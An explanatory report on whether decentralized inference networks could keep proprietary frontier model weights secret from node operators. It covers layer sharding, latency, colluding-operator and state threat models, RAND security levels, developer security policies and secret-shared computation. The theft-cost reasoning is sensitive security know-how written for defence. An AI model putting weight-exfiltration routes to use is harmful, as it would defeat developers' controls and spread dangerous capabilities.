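# Could decentralized inference networks safely host proprietary frontier model weights?

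## What decentralized inference networks are and what they serve today

A decentralized inference network runs AI models on computers that belong to many separate people and firms and are connected over the public internet. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Most commercial AI services do this in data centers controlled by one company. A decentralized network spreads the work across gaming PCs, university servers and rented machines, whose owners volunteer them or earn money or crypto tokens for their use. Each machine is called a node, and its operator is whoever owns and physically controls it. Many of these networks are permissionless, meaning anyone can connect a machine without an identity check.

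That openness is harmless for some models but alarming for others. A trained model's weights are the billions of learned numbers inside it, and whoever has all of them can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish their weights, but the developers of most frontier models, the most capable of their time, keep them secret and sell access. Whether such a developer could put a secret model on strangers' machines depends first on which parts of the model go on whose computer and how quickly those parts can work together.

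### One token at a time, on many machines

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To get the next token, a computer passes the text so far through the model's layers, which are dozens of similar blocks of arithmetic. Each layer works on the numbers, called activations, that the previous layer produced. The last layer gives probabilities for the next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The computer caches its earlier work, so each new pass processes only the newest token. That token must still go through every layer, and a pass cannot start until the previous one has finished, because it needs the token that pass produced.

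Large models do not fit on one ordinary machine. BLOOM, released in 2022, has 176 billion weights, which take up 352 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk et al., 2022) planned for volunteers whose graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic) had as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. At that size, BLOOM needs 44 nodes. Storing each weight in one byte cut this to 22, with almost no loss on standard tests. The attention cache also needs memory, and for a model the size of GPT-3 it takes 9.6 gigabytes for a single text of 2,048 tokens (Borzunov, Ryabinin et al., 2023, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*). A user with one GPU can run BLOOM by swapping layers in and out of ordinary memory, but this takes at least 5.5 seconds per token even on very good hardware.

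Inference networks that run over the internet split a model between its layers. Each node holds a shard, usually a run of consecutive layers, and passes its activations to the node with the next run. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, describes a network of the same name in which the first node takes the first sixteen layers, the next node takes the following sixteen, and so on through the model. The split is invisible to the user's software, which connects to an address on its own computer. The messages between nodes are small, with the activations for one token coming to 24 kilobytes for a model the size of GPT-3. A network could instead give each machine a slice of every layer, but then all the machines would have to exchange results inside each layer. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues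 (2026) regard that as workable only for machines wired closely together.

A chain of nodes that together hold one copy of every layer forms one replica of the model. A network runs many replicas to serve many users, so each layer is on several machines.

In Petals, the user's own computer also holds part of the model, the embedding tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. For BLOOM, these tables contain 3.6 billion weights, under 3 percent of the model. This arrangement is a sensible way to save traffic when the weights are public, but a developer with secret weights would have to redesign it because it would put part of the model on every customer's computer.

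### How nodes find, schedule and replace each other

Most of the networks described below descend from Petals, which researchers from Yandex, HSE University, Hugging Face and the University of Washington built in 2022. Its nodes jointly maintain a directory, called a distributed hash table, instead of relying on a central list of machines. Each node announces there which model layers it holds and how fast it runs them. A new node reads the directory and takes on the consecutive layers where the network is slowest. Nodes periodically check whether rearranging the layers would raise total output, and if so they switch to other layers. The user's software measures its delay to nearby nodes and picks the chain of nodes that should take the least time.

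Volunteers also switch their machines off, and when a node disappears, its cache is lost. To recover, Petals keeps a copy on the user's computer of everything it has sent to each stage of the chain. When a node drops out, the software finds another with the same layers and replays the stored inputs to it. Borzunov and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a small version of BLOOM, using four GPUs in one machine and artificial failures. On texts of 1,024 tokens, with one message in a thousand failing, Petals ran at 7.76 steps a second, compared with 0.48 for a system that started over after each failure. With no failures, Petals was slower, at 10.7 steps a second against 15.5.

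Petals leaves each node to look after itself, and Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, blame that for idle GPUs and badly placed layers. Parallax, from the company Gradient and two universities, plans for the whole pool. Its scheduler sorts the GPUs by how many layers each can hold. Then, for every possible number of replicas $k$, it searches for the assignment that uses the fewest shards in total, $s^*(k)$, and it settles on the $k$ with the highest score

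$$Z(k) = \frac{k^{\alpha}}{T_{\text{comp}} + \frac{s^*(k)}{k}\, r}$$

where $T_{\text{comp}}$ is the computing time for one replica, $r$ the average delay between neighboring nodes, and $\alpha$ a dial for how much extra replicas count. The bottom of the fraction is roughly the time one pass takes. The scheduler keeps each chain inside one region, and shifts layers toward the faster GPUs in the chain.

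In the second step, which runs when a request comes in, the scheduler picks the fastest path from the first layer to the last, using shards from different replicas if that helps. It relies on the current speeds and the delays between nodes, which the nodes publish every second or two. A node that joins receives layers starting from the one backed by the least memory. When a node leaves, its directory entries expire. If a layer then has no host or the load is too uneven, the scheduler replans the whole pool. Planning takes under 10 milliseconds for 256 GPUs, but nodes assigned different layers must still load the new weights.

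Both systems assign each new node the layers the network is short of, and move nodes between blocks of layers as conditions change. This works well for a public model, but it would spread a secret model's weights among node operators. An operator who saved every shard their machine received could eventually gather a good part of the model without accomplices, and could do so faster by running many nodes. In *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, a draft for the internet's standards body that has since expired, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let participants generate their own identities and accept that one adversary may hold several unless some other mechanism prevents it.

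### How fast a chain can run

Because the tokens come strictly one after another, the time for each is easy to write down:

$$\text{time per token} = \text{computing time} + \text{number of hops} \times \text{delay per hop}$$

If a model runs across a chain of eight nodes with a 40-millisecond delay on every hop, each token takes 320 milliseconds before counting any computation. That covers seven hops down the chain and an eighth to return the result to where the next token starts. One user would get about three tokens a second, which is slower than most people read, and a model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would keep that user waiting for nearly half an hour. Faster chips barely help because the delay comes from the network. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* but leave out the return hop,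 which would make the delay 280 milliseconds.

Measurements from Petals are consistent with this. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM at two network delays, keeping bandwidth at 100 megabits a second. The last column below is calculated from the speeds they measured.

| Servers | Tokens/s, round trip under 5 ms | Tokens/s, round trip 100 ms | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, each with a large data-center GPU | 1.66 | 1.23 | 0.21 s |
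| 12 smaller virtual ones | 1.24 | 0.57 | 0.95 s |

The longer round trip adds 70 to 80 milliseconds per server in both rows, so the delay grows with the length of the chain, as the rule predicts. When the same team used 14 real servers across Europe and North America, one user got 0.83 tokens a second.

Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but one with a trillion weights at one byte each would need at least 32 nodes if each used a consumer card with 32 gigabytes of memory. At 40 milliseconds per hop, network delay alone would add about 1.3 seconds per token. A shorter chain of machines with more memory would reduce that delay, and Parallax's planner favors shorter chains. This conflicts with any hope of keeping a model secret by splitting it, which would work better with many small shards.

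Batching, the usual remedy for slow networks, raises the operator's total output but doesn't speed up any one user's text. After a GPU sends off one user's activations, it can work on other users' requests instead of sitting idle until that user's next token. Many users' messages can also travel together with little extra delay. With a hundred users, the eight-node chain may produce 300 tokens a second in total, but each user still gets three, because every token must make all eight hops. When eight people used a 12-server Petals chain at the same time, each saw a slowdown of only about 20 percent, so total output rose more than sixfold.

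Even the gain in total output has a limit. Chen and colleagues add to each hop's delay the time needed to send the batch's activations, which is their size divided by the link's bandwidth. They split a 30-billion-weight model over three GPUs, first in a data center and then across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with 32 requests in each batch. Communication took 17.8 percent of the time in the data center and 56.6 percent across the three states. The batch's activations came to 416 kilobytes at each stage, which take about 44 milliseconds to send over the slowest link. Chen and colleagues say their own system, BloomBee, is for people with offline work, such as processing documents overnight, who care about total output and can wait.

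One trick does speed up a single user. In speculative decoding a small, quick model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If it accepts $k$ tokens, the chain pays for its hops once and not $k$ times:

$$k\,(t_0 + (N-1)\,t_1) \;\longrightarrow\; k\,t_0 + (N-1)\,t_1$$

with $t_0$ the computing time per token, $t_1$ the delay per hop and $N$ the number of nodes. Four accepted tokens per pass would cut the delay in the eight-node example to 80 milliseconds per token, or 12 tokens a second at the very best. Song and colleagues measured speedups of up to 2.59 times, though with models of only 8 billion weights on machines joined by 100-gigabit data-center cable. Over real internet links it is less simple: Chen and colleagues found that shipping the guesses around could make total output worse than no guessing at all, until they added a filter to drop the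 poor guesses before sending.

The best-known recent test of ordinary sharded serving is Parallax's own. Tong and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open-weight model, on five RTX 5090 and two RTX 4090 cards, which are high-end gaming GPUs. The machines were about 10 milliseconds apart over public networks. Parallax reached up to 3.6 times the throughput of HexGen (0.40 requests a second against 0.11), and 1.58 times on average. HexGen is an earlier system for mixed GPUs that two of the same researchers helped build. The abstract mentions "real volunteer nodes", but the researchers provisioned the machines themselves in several data centers, so the test included no home connections and no owners disconnecting their machines partway through an answer. The model was also small enough to keep network delay low. At two bytes per weight it fits on three or four such cards, which at 10 milliseconds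 a hop means a delay of 30 or 40 milliseconds per token. The result is good evidence that Parallax schedules better than HexGen, but it provides almost no evidence about serving on volunteers' machines and little about models thirty times the size. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) repeats one of Parallax's figures in its survey of earlier work but includes no comparison of its own, since its system uses different chips.

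A more radical way around the rule is to generate all the tokens at once. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a model that starts with random noise in place of the whole answer and refines every position as the answer moves from block to block, so one trip down the chain produces the complete output. Toth and Oprisa served it from three GPU hosts in three regions. A version with 10 billion weights generated 128 tokens in 0.38 seconds, or 335 tokens a second. A 51-billion-weight version generated 24 tokens a second, and a 76-billion-weight version generated 4.45, with answers of only eight tokens.

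Those weights were random, which is adequate for timing messages and arithmetic but doesn't show whether a trained model of that size and design would write anything worth reading. Toth and Oprisa trained only small versions, which learned to predict Wikipedia text byte by byte. Their baseline is more relevant to a developer who already has a trained model that writes token by token. An ordinary token-by-token chain on the same hosts, also with random weights, reached 2.80 to 2.86 tokens a second, nearly the same speed as the eight-node example but with only three machines.

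### What the networks serve

Petals has never had secret weights to protect. Its builders defended it in 2022 on the ground that "all models we serve are already in open access". Its instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, invite volunteers to host a listed model or any other from Hugging Face's Model Hub, a public library of downloadable models. The largest model listed was Llama 3.1, Meta's openly published model with 405 billion weights. By mid-2026 the code had not changed for more than a year, so Petals is now largely inactive, though its design is still in use.

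Mesh LLM, one of the successors, has a catalog of more than 40 models, from half a billion weights to 235 billion, and its nodes can join a public mesh or form a private one. Nodes find each other without a central server through a gossip protocol, sharing which models each one holds. A request runs on the user's own machine if the model fits there, or goes to a peer that already has it loaded. Mesh LLM splits a model into shards only when it is too big for any single machine. SwarmLLM, which its developers still labeled alpha software on GitHub in September 2026, also pools machines to run models of 70 billion weights or more. Parallax's developers tested it only on open models.

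Chutes, a commercial service, sells inference through Bittensor, a network with its own cryptocurrency. Bittensor is divided into specialized markets called subnets, of which there were 128 in March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). In each subnet, participants called miners do the work, validators score it, and the protocol pays both. Chutes' *Pricing* page shows 56 live instances of a single Qwen model, which suggests that each instance is a complete copy on one operator's hardware rather than a model split across machines connected over the internet. If so, the speed rule hardly matters to Chutes, but each operator has the entire model.

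Every model named on Chutes' *AI Models* page has publicly available weights. They include Google's Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, and several of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest with 397 billion weights. Chutes also serves GLM-5.2, another open model, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights and is also offered by Phala, according to Phala's *MiMo-V2-Flash* page. Chutes advertises "top SOTA OSS Models", meaning the best open-source models.

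None of these catalogs lists a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. But Chutes also rents out sealed GPUs by the second, and a customer could privately deploy a model with secret weights on them without it appearing in any public list. Some small firm may well have done so. It would be surprising if a frontier developer had, and there is no public sign of one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, an August survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), found that decentralized infrastructure had "yet to see real adoption in the mainstream AI community".

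Decentralized inference networks can serve open models without worrying about theft, because an operator who wants the weights can download them from the same place the network did. Whatever the networks' record since 2022 shows about speed and reliability, it is almost no evidence that they can keep weights secret, because nobody has had a reason to try to steal them.

### Private for whom

The word "private" appears throughout these companies' websites and could easily mislead readers, since it nearly always refers to the customer's prompt. Prompt privacy is a real concern. In Petals, the first node in the chain receives rows from a table that anyone can download, so it can look up which tokens the user typed. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022, and the package's page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, still advises people with sensitive data to set up a private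 swarm among machines they trust.

Chutes goes further by running its featured models in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip meant to hide code and data from the machine's own operator. A separate tool encrypts each request on the customer's computer, and the request stays encrypted until it is inside the sealed area, according to *Chutes Introduces End-to-End Encryption for AI Inference* on the trade site TAO Daily. TAO Daily's *Chutes Deploys GLM-5.2 With Hardware-Level Privacy and Frontier Coding Capabilities* praises the result as confidential, which can apply only to the customer's text because GLM-5.2's weights are public. On its *Private inference* page, Chutes tells customers not to claim cryptographic proof of the hardware's state unless the full check has run.

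Hiding a user's prompt from a node does not hide the model's weights. Homomorphic encryption, for instance, lets the node compute on a prompt it cannot read, but the node normally holds the weights unencrypted in its memory. *Complete Security and Privacy for AI Inference in Decentralized Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the company Nesa, proposes a variant of this method for users' data. The paper does treat weights as secret in its zero-knowledge proofs, which let a node show that it ran the agreed computation without revealing what it used. But those weights belong to the node, which hides them from the central server that checks its work. A frontier developer would instead need to keep its weights secret from the node.

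Sealed hardware is the exception because, as Allen and colleagues note, it can in principle hide both the program and the user's input. If it works as intended, Chutes's machines could protect a secret model with much the same equipment that now protects prompts.

But a failure of that protection matters much more for a secret frontier model than for an open one. An operator who breaks the protection around an open model can read some users' conversations on that machine while the break lasts. With a secret frontier model, if the node holds a full copy, the operator can steal all the weights. Every other replica in the network contains the same weights, and no later repair can make them secret again.

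## Setting the security requirement for secret weights

Because nobody can undo a leak of weights, a network that hosts them has to prevent the first one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief avoids nearly all the expense. RAND knew of one permanent leak of a frontier model, or two on a looser count, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

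Losing control of access is much easier to repair than losing the weights. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to a few contractors who had used a software flaw to get an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Once Anthropic knew, it contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, but if they had, the quick containment would not have helped.

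Weights stop being secret once a single copy leaks. Suppose 1,000 operators each hold the whole model, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that it stays secret all year is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. If only 30 equally reliable people held it, the chance would be 97 percent, and a company can choose and monitor those 30.

The owner may also never find out about a theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place. RAND noted that most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced attackers go undiscovered for years. National security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of known leaks from a network is therefore weak evidence that its weights are secure.

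No hosting is perfectly secure, and customers can train an imitation on a model's answers wherever it runs. A network can therefore sensibly be called safe if it gives no likely attacker a materially better chance of getting a working copy than the developer's own data centers would. For the most dangerous models, even those data centers may not be secure enough, and the network would then have to be more secure than they are.

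### Who would try to take them

Research on AI services has mostly overlooked the adversary who matters most for decentralized hosting, a machine operator who steals the developer's weights. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 120 studies by six kinds of adversary. One is a provider who reads customers' data or substitutes a different model, but none is an operator who steals weights, even though the paper lists decentralized deployment among the four ways to offer a model.

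Even the weakest such adversary, a single curious operator, can read the machine's disk and memory, take it apart, and spend months on it.

Operators acting together are more dangerous, and splitting the model does little to stop them. Take a trillion-weight model on 32 nodes, and suppose each machine that joins receives one of the 32 shards at random. To collect all $n$ shards, an attacker needs on average

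$$n\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

machines, which for $n = 32$ is about 130. The size of the network hardly matters, so 100,000 honest nodes protect the model no better than 1,000. One machine that leaves and rejoins about 130 times does just as well, and an attacker who can choose which layers to host needs only 32. Cutting the model into 320 shards would raise the average to about 2,000 machines, but at 40 milliseconds a hop each token would then take nearly 13 seconds.

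A criminal group can rent those machines or approach the people who own them. RAND points out that a recruiter need not reveal who is paying or why, and can describe the job as trying out a new product. Node operators would be easy to approach this way, since they already install software for money. Threats also work, since even minor criminals can find out where someone lives. These groups are also getting stronger, because, as Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns, AI models increasingly help less-resourced attackers.

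States are the most capable attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes the worst case as roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such a state could own a large part of a permissionless network and compel operators on its own territory. RAND warns that organizations have a much harder time protecting themselves in countries whose intelligence services act against domestic targets, and a worldwide network would have nodes in many of those countries.

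### RAND's levels, and where a network of strangers fails them

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on interviews with 32 experts and a catalog of 38 ways to steal weights. Each level describes the protection needed against a stronger class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below. Many of the measures assume that the owner controls the building, the staff or the outgoing traffic.

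| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that assume control | On strangers' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Weights mainly in cloud providers' guarded data centers | Encrypted storage still works, but there are no guards |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Only authorized people enter the data center; the owner tracks every copy | Operators admit whom they like and can copy unseen |
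| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices; an insider-threat program; tight limits on access | The owner has nobody on site |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data; no personal devices near the machines; sealed hardware where available | Operators control their own cables; only the sealed hardware carries over |
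| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters | Nodes must be online to work |

Decentralized networks already have a problem at SL2, which is meant to stop opportunistic hackers and does not cover insiders. Every operator on such a network has an insider's physical access, and nobody has vetted them.

A defender of these networks could fairly reply that guards exist to keep people away from machines that would reveal their contents, so they would be unnecessary if a node revealed nothing even to its owner. RAND leaves some room for this argument. It says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and accepts that an organization may reach the same goal in a slightly different way. Its experts also agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing, which uses sealed hardware to protect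 data during computation, was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

But RAND recommends sealed hardware in addition to the guards. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security, and SL5 for eight. A network that relied on sealed chips alone would have only one, and chip makers currently exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. That layer would have to be much stronger than any single layer in a data center, because no other layer would protect the weights if it failed.

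In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable. Since then Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard for it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed, though not all contributors necessarily endorse the whole draft. The draft requires any system that uses the weights directly, including for inference, to sit in a "weight enclave" inside a single building. The building must have no wireless devices, no windows unless safety codes require them, and two cleared people present at all times. Enclaves at different sites may not connect directly over a network, which rules out passing activations from one site to the next.

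The draft's last line of defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Theft then takes at least

$$\text{time to steal} = \frac{\text{size of the weights}}{\text{outgoing data rate}}$$

Extracting a one-terabyte model would take almost four months if outbound traffic were limited to 100 kilobytes a second, and more than three years at 10 kilobytes a second. Some of RAND's experts called this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly hamper legitimate work. It would matter little on a decentralized network, because the network has to send the weights out to every new node, and operators can copy a shard on their own machine without sending anything.

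Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft mainly for a laboratory that uses its models internally to automate AI research. The network it describes has no components open to the public, so the draft is a poor standard for an ordinary commercial service. But it follows the same principle as RAND's lists, which is to keep the weights in a few guarded places. Decentralized hosting gives up this concentration, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on research know-how, treats as the main advantage weights have over know-how. Know-how is scattered through code, documents and people's heads, but weights "can be centralized and secured".

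### What developers have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's policy all tie security to what the developer's models can do. In 2024 RAND noted that such frameworks did not yet contain concrete security plans. Anthropic has since described its security measures in considerable detail, and most of them depend on controlling people and places.

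In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it planned for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). No employee would have lasting, high-privilege access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would have to use a hardware key, give a reason and get another employee's approval. Security staff would regularly search the premises for intruders and listening devices. Anthropic activated ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people authorize access to weights.

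An operator who owns the machine has lasting access to it, there are no premises for the weights' owner to search, and nobody can enforce a bandwidth limit on another person's router. Anthropic planned to plant fake weights that raise an alarm when somebody touches them, and a network could still use this control by handing out fake shards. But the weights' owner can't see what happens on an operator's disk, so a fake shard would expose a thief only if the thief used it or tried to sell it.

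In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 standard covers. This gap is tolerable when insiders are employees the company chose and monitors, but it would be enormous on a permissionless network, where a skilled attacker could become an insider by connecting a computer.

Anthropic is also moving toward more isolation. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, it reported building prototypes of its main workflows cut off from outside networks, and said it planned to run inference in isolated environments in the near future. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It had put less effort into the corresponding physical controls, and it added the physical security of data centers to its goals because it is building more data centers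 of its own.

### How high the bar should be

How much secrecy a model needs depends on how much harm a leak would do and how long the harm would last. If a commercial model is six months ahead of the best open models, the secret loses most of its value once an open model catches up, so a defense that takes thieves a year to break is good enough. Thieves would also struggle to sell the model openly. Large, heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centers, according to NTIA, a US government agency that studied models with public weights, and legal takedown requests are more likely to work there.

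A model withheld as dangerous has no such expiry date, because the harm from a leak could continue until society had some defense against it. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release one of its models outside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also calls for stronger security as models become more capable. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the policy calls for developers to take precautions against opportunistic theft. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to create new ones, or fully automate AI research, the policy calls for security at roughly SL4.

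These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original policy was stricter and included a promise to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The SL4 recommendation therefore describes what would be safe, and a company could fall short of it without breaking a promise.

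A developer also cannot choose the lower bar just because a product is on public sale. The bar has to depend on what the weights can do without their safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5, which anyone could use, had the same weights as its invitation-only Mythos 5, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Fable 5 had a broader set of filters that block dangerous requests. Such filters run alongside the model, so a thief with Fable 5's weights could leave them out and would have Mythos 5.

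For a commercial model with no dangerous abilities, something close to SL3 seems reasonable, since the likely thieves are criminals, competitors and the operators themselves. A model that its developer withholds as dangerous needs at least SL4, and some such models would need more.

### Five tests for a hosting scheme

Strangers' machines don't meet most of the measures on these lists, so a network can only be judged fairly by its results. A network that hosts secret weights should pass five tests.

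1. Secrecy from the operators. The weights must stay secret from a coalition that holds every shard of at least one replica, and at least one member must be free to open the machine and work on it for months. A scheme may assume that some operators won't cooperate with the rest, but then it must explain how the developer knows they are separate people. On a permissionless network one person can appear as hundreds. For a dangerous model, the coalition should include a state.

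2. Usable speed. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through about five tokens a second, which is the least a chat service can offer. Models that reason at length before answering need far more: even at 50 tokens a second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 seconds. The eight-node chain fell short of five with no protection at all, and protection can only slow it down.

3. Bearable cost. The comparison is with the same model in an ordinary data center, after counting payments to operators and any extra computing that the protection requires. If a scheme multiplied RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens by a thousand, a 500-word answer would cost more than $3.

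4. The owner's power to stop the service and change the model. Anthropic could contain its contractor problem in 90 minutes because the model was running on machines it controlled. On a network, an operator could disconnect a node and keep it running in private. The node must therefore need something that only the owner can supply, such as a key that expires, and old copies must become useless when the owner replaces or withdraws the model. This power lasts only as long as secrecy does, since nobody can switch off a stolen copy.

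5. The power to detect misuse. NTIA observed that when people run a model themselves, its developer has less ability to monitor misuse than when they reach it through the developer's own service. A secret model on a network needs the same filters and records it would have in a data center, in a place where operators can neither read nor disable them. This conflicts with the privacy that decentralized services like to advertise, because the owner must be able to check requests that the network hides from everyone else. Operators need watching as well, and a scheme should leave some trace when one of them tampers with a node.

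## Costing secret-shared inference over the public internet

Multi-party computation (MPC), a cryptographic method that needs no special chips, can meet the first of the five tests, secrecy from the operators. The developer splits every weight into random-looking pieces and gives each piece to a different host. The hosts run the model together on the pieces, and no host ever sees a weight. However, the hosts must exchange a huge number of messages while they work, and they could recover the weights by combining their pieces.

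### Computing with numbers nobody holds

The simplest way to split a number is additive secret sharing. Suppose the hosts keep only the last two digits of every result, so that 99 plus 1 makes 0. To hide a weight of 7, the developer draws a random number, say 62, and gives it to host A. Host B gets 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which leaves 7. Host B can't learn anything about the weight from the 45 alone, because the weight could be any number from 0 to 99, depending on what A holds. Real systems do the same with much larger numbers, usually 64 bits long.

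Hosts can add secret-shared numbers without exchanging messages. For example, if they work modulo 100, they might hold an activation of 5 as 81 and 24, and a 7 as 62 and 45. Host A adds 81 and 62 to get 43, and host B adds 24 and 45 to get 69. Together these make 112, which is 12 modulo 100, the sum of 5 and 7.

Multiplication is harder because the product depends on pieces that sit on different machines. The standard solution uses random numbers prepared before the request arrives. Each set, called a Beaver triple, consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$, all split between the hosts so that neither host knows any of the three.

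| | True value | Host A's piece | Host B's piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| Activation $x$ | 5 | 81 | 24 |
| Random $a$ | 30 | 48 | 82 |
| Random $b$ | 11 | 95 | 16 |
| $c = ab$ | 30 (from 330) | 73 | 57 |

Tang, Wang and Annavaram (2026), in *LRD-MPC*, set out the procedure for whole matrices. With single numbers it goes like this:

1. Each host subtracts its piece of $a$ from its piece of $w$, and its piece of $b$ from its piece of $x$. Host A gets 14 and 86, host B gets 63 and 8.
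2. The hosts send each other these results and add them. Both now know $E = w - a = 77$ and $U = x - b = 94$.
3. Each host computes $c + E\,b + a\,U$ from its own pieces of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and host A also adds $E\,U$. Host A ends with 38 and host B with 97.

The two results make 135, which leaves 35, or 7 times 5. It works because

$$w\,x = (a+E)(b+U) = c + E\,b + a\,U + E\,U$$

Publishing 77 reveals nothing about the weight, since $a$ is random and neither host knows it. But if the hosts reused $a$ to hide a second weight, subtracting the two published numbers would reveal the difference between the weights. Each mask can therefore safely hide only one secret, so the hosts need an enormous stock of fresh triples.

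Only step 2 uses the network. Hosts can multiply two large matrices in one network exchange, called a round, so matrix multiplication needs few rounds even though it makes up most of a model's arithmetic.

### Why the small steps take the most rounds

Between matrix multiplications, each layer performs operations that are trivial on an ordinary computer. Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. An activation function transforms each number nonlinearly, for example by replacing negative values with zero. Normalization rescales a list to keep its values in a steady range. These operations involve comparisons, exponentials, division and square roots, none of which the hosts can compute by working separately on their pieces.

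Whether a number is negative depends on the sum of its two pieces, including carries, and neither piece alone reveals the answer. The hosts have to work through the number's bits together, combining them in pairs, then pairs of pairs. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the simplest activation function takes $\lceil \log_2 \ell \rceil + 6$ rounds of communication for numbers of $\ell$ bits, or 12 rounds at 61 bits. Finding the largest number in a list works like a knockout tournament in which each match takes 12 rounds, so a list of 128 numbers requires seven stages and 84 rounds.

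Softmax begins with just such a tournament. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, give the full recipe for their system. The hosts find the largest score and subtract it from all the others, so that no score is above zero. They compare each score with −14, below which the exponential is too small to matter. They approximate the exponential of the rest by

$$e^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{x}{32}\right)^{32}$$

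which takes five squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before. Then they add up the results, compute one reciprocal, and multiply every number by it. PUMA's activation function needs three comparisons and two polynomials, and its normalization needs an inverse square root followed by two more multiplications. After most multiplications the hosts must also drop surplus digits, which, as Tang and colleagues point out, can cost yet another round.

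A newer technique, function secret sharing, replaces many of these exchanges with work done in advance. A trusted dealer splits a function such as "is this number below 3?" into two keys. When a request comes in, the hosts publish the number with a random mask added, and each evaluates its own key on the masked value to get one piece of the answer. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) builds all the model's element-by-element functions from two such evaluations, one for the comparisons and one to look up the right polynomial's coefficients. Each key works only once, and a single pass through BERT-base, a 110-million-weight text classifier that Google released in 2018, uses 13.7 gigabytes of keys.

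### Who holds the weights

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 systems published since 2022, 49 of which protect both the user's input and the model. These 49 usually protect the model from the customer. In the common two-party design, the customer's computer and the company's server run the protocol together. The server has the weights on its own disk, and the cryptography keeps the customer from learning them. A stranger who owned the server would have the model, so this design would not protect weights on a decentralized network.

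Hosting a model with strangers requires that each host hold the weights only in pieces. In PUMA, the model's owner splits the weights and the customer splits the input among three computing parties, none of which sees either. To make multiplication faster, PUMA splits every number into three pieces and gives each party two of them, so any two parties who cooperate can rebuild the whole model. The general protocol that Tang and colleagues use keeps the model secret as long as at least one party doesn't collude, however many parties there are.

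FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default and hides only the prompt and the activations. Ma and colleagues say their method also works when the weights are secret-shared, but multiplying by a hidden weight never takes less work than multiplying by a known one. A cost estimate based on their default figures is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

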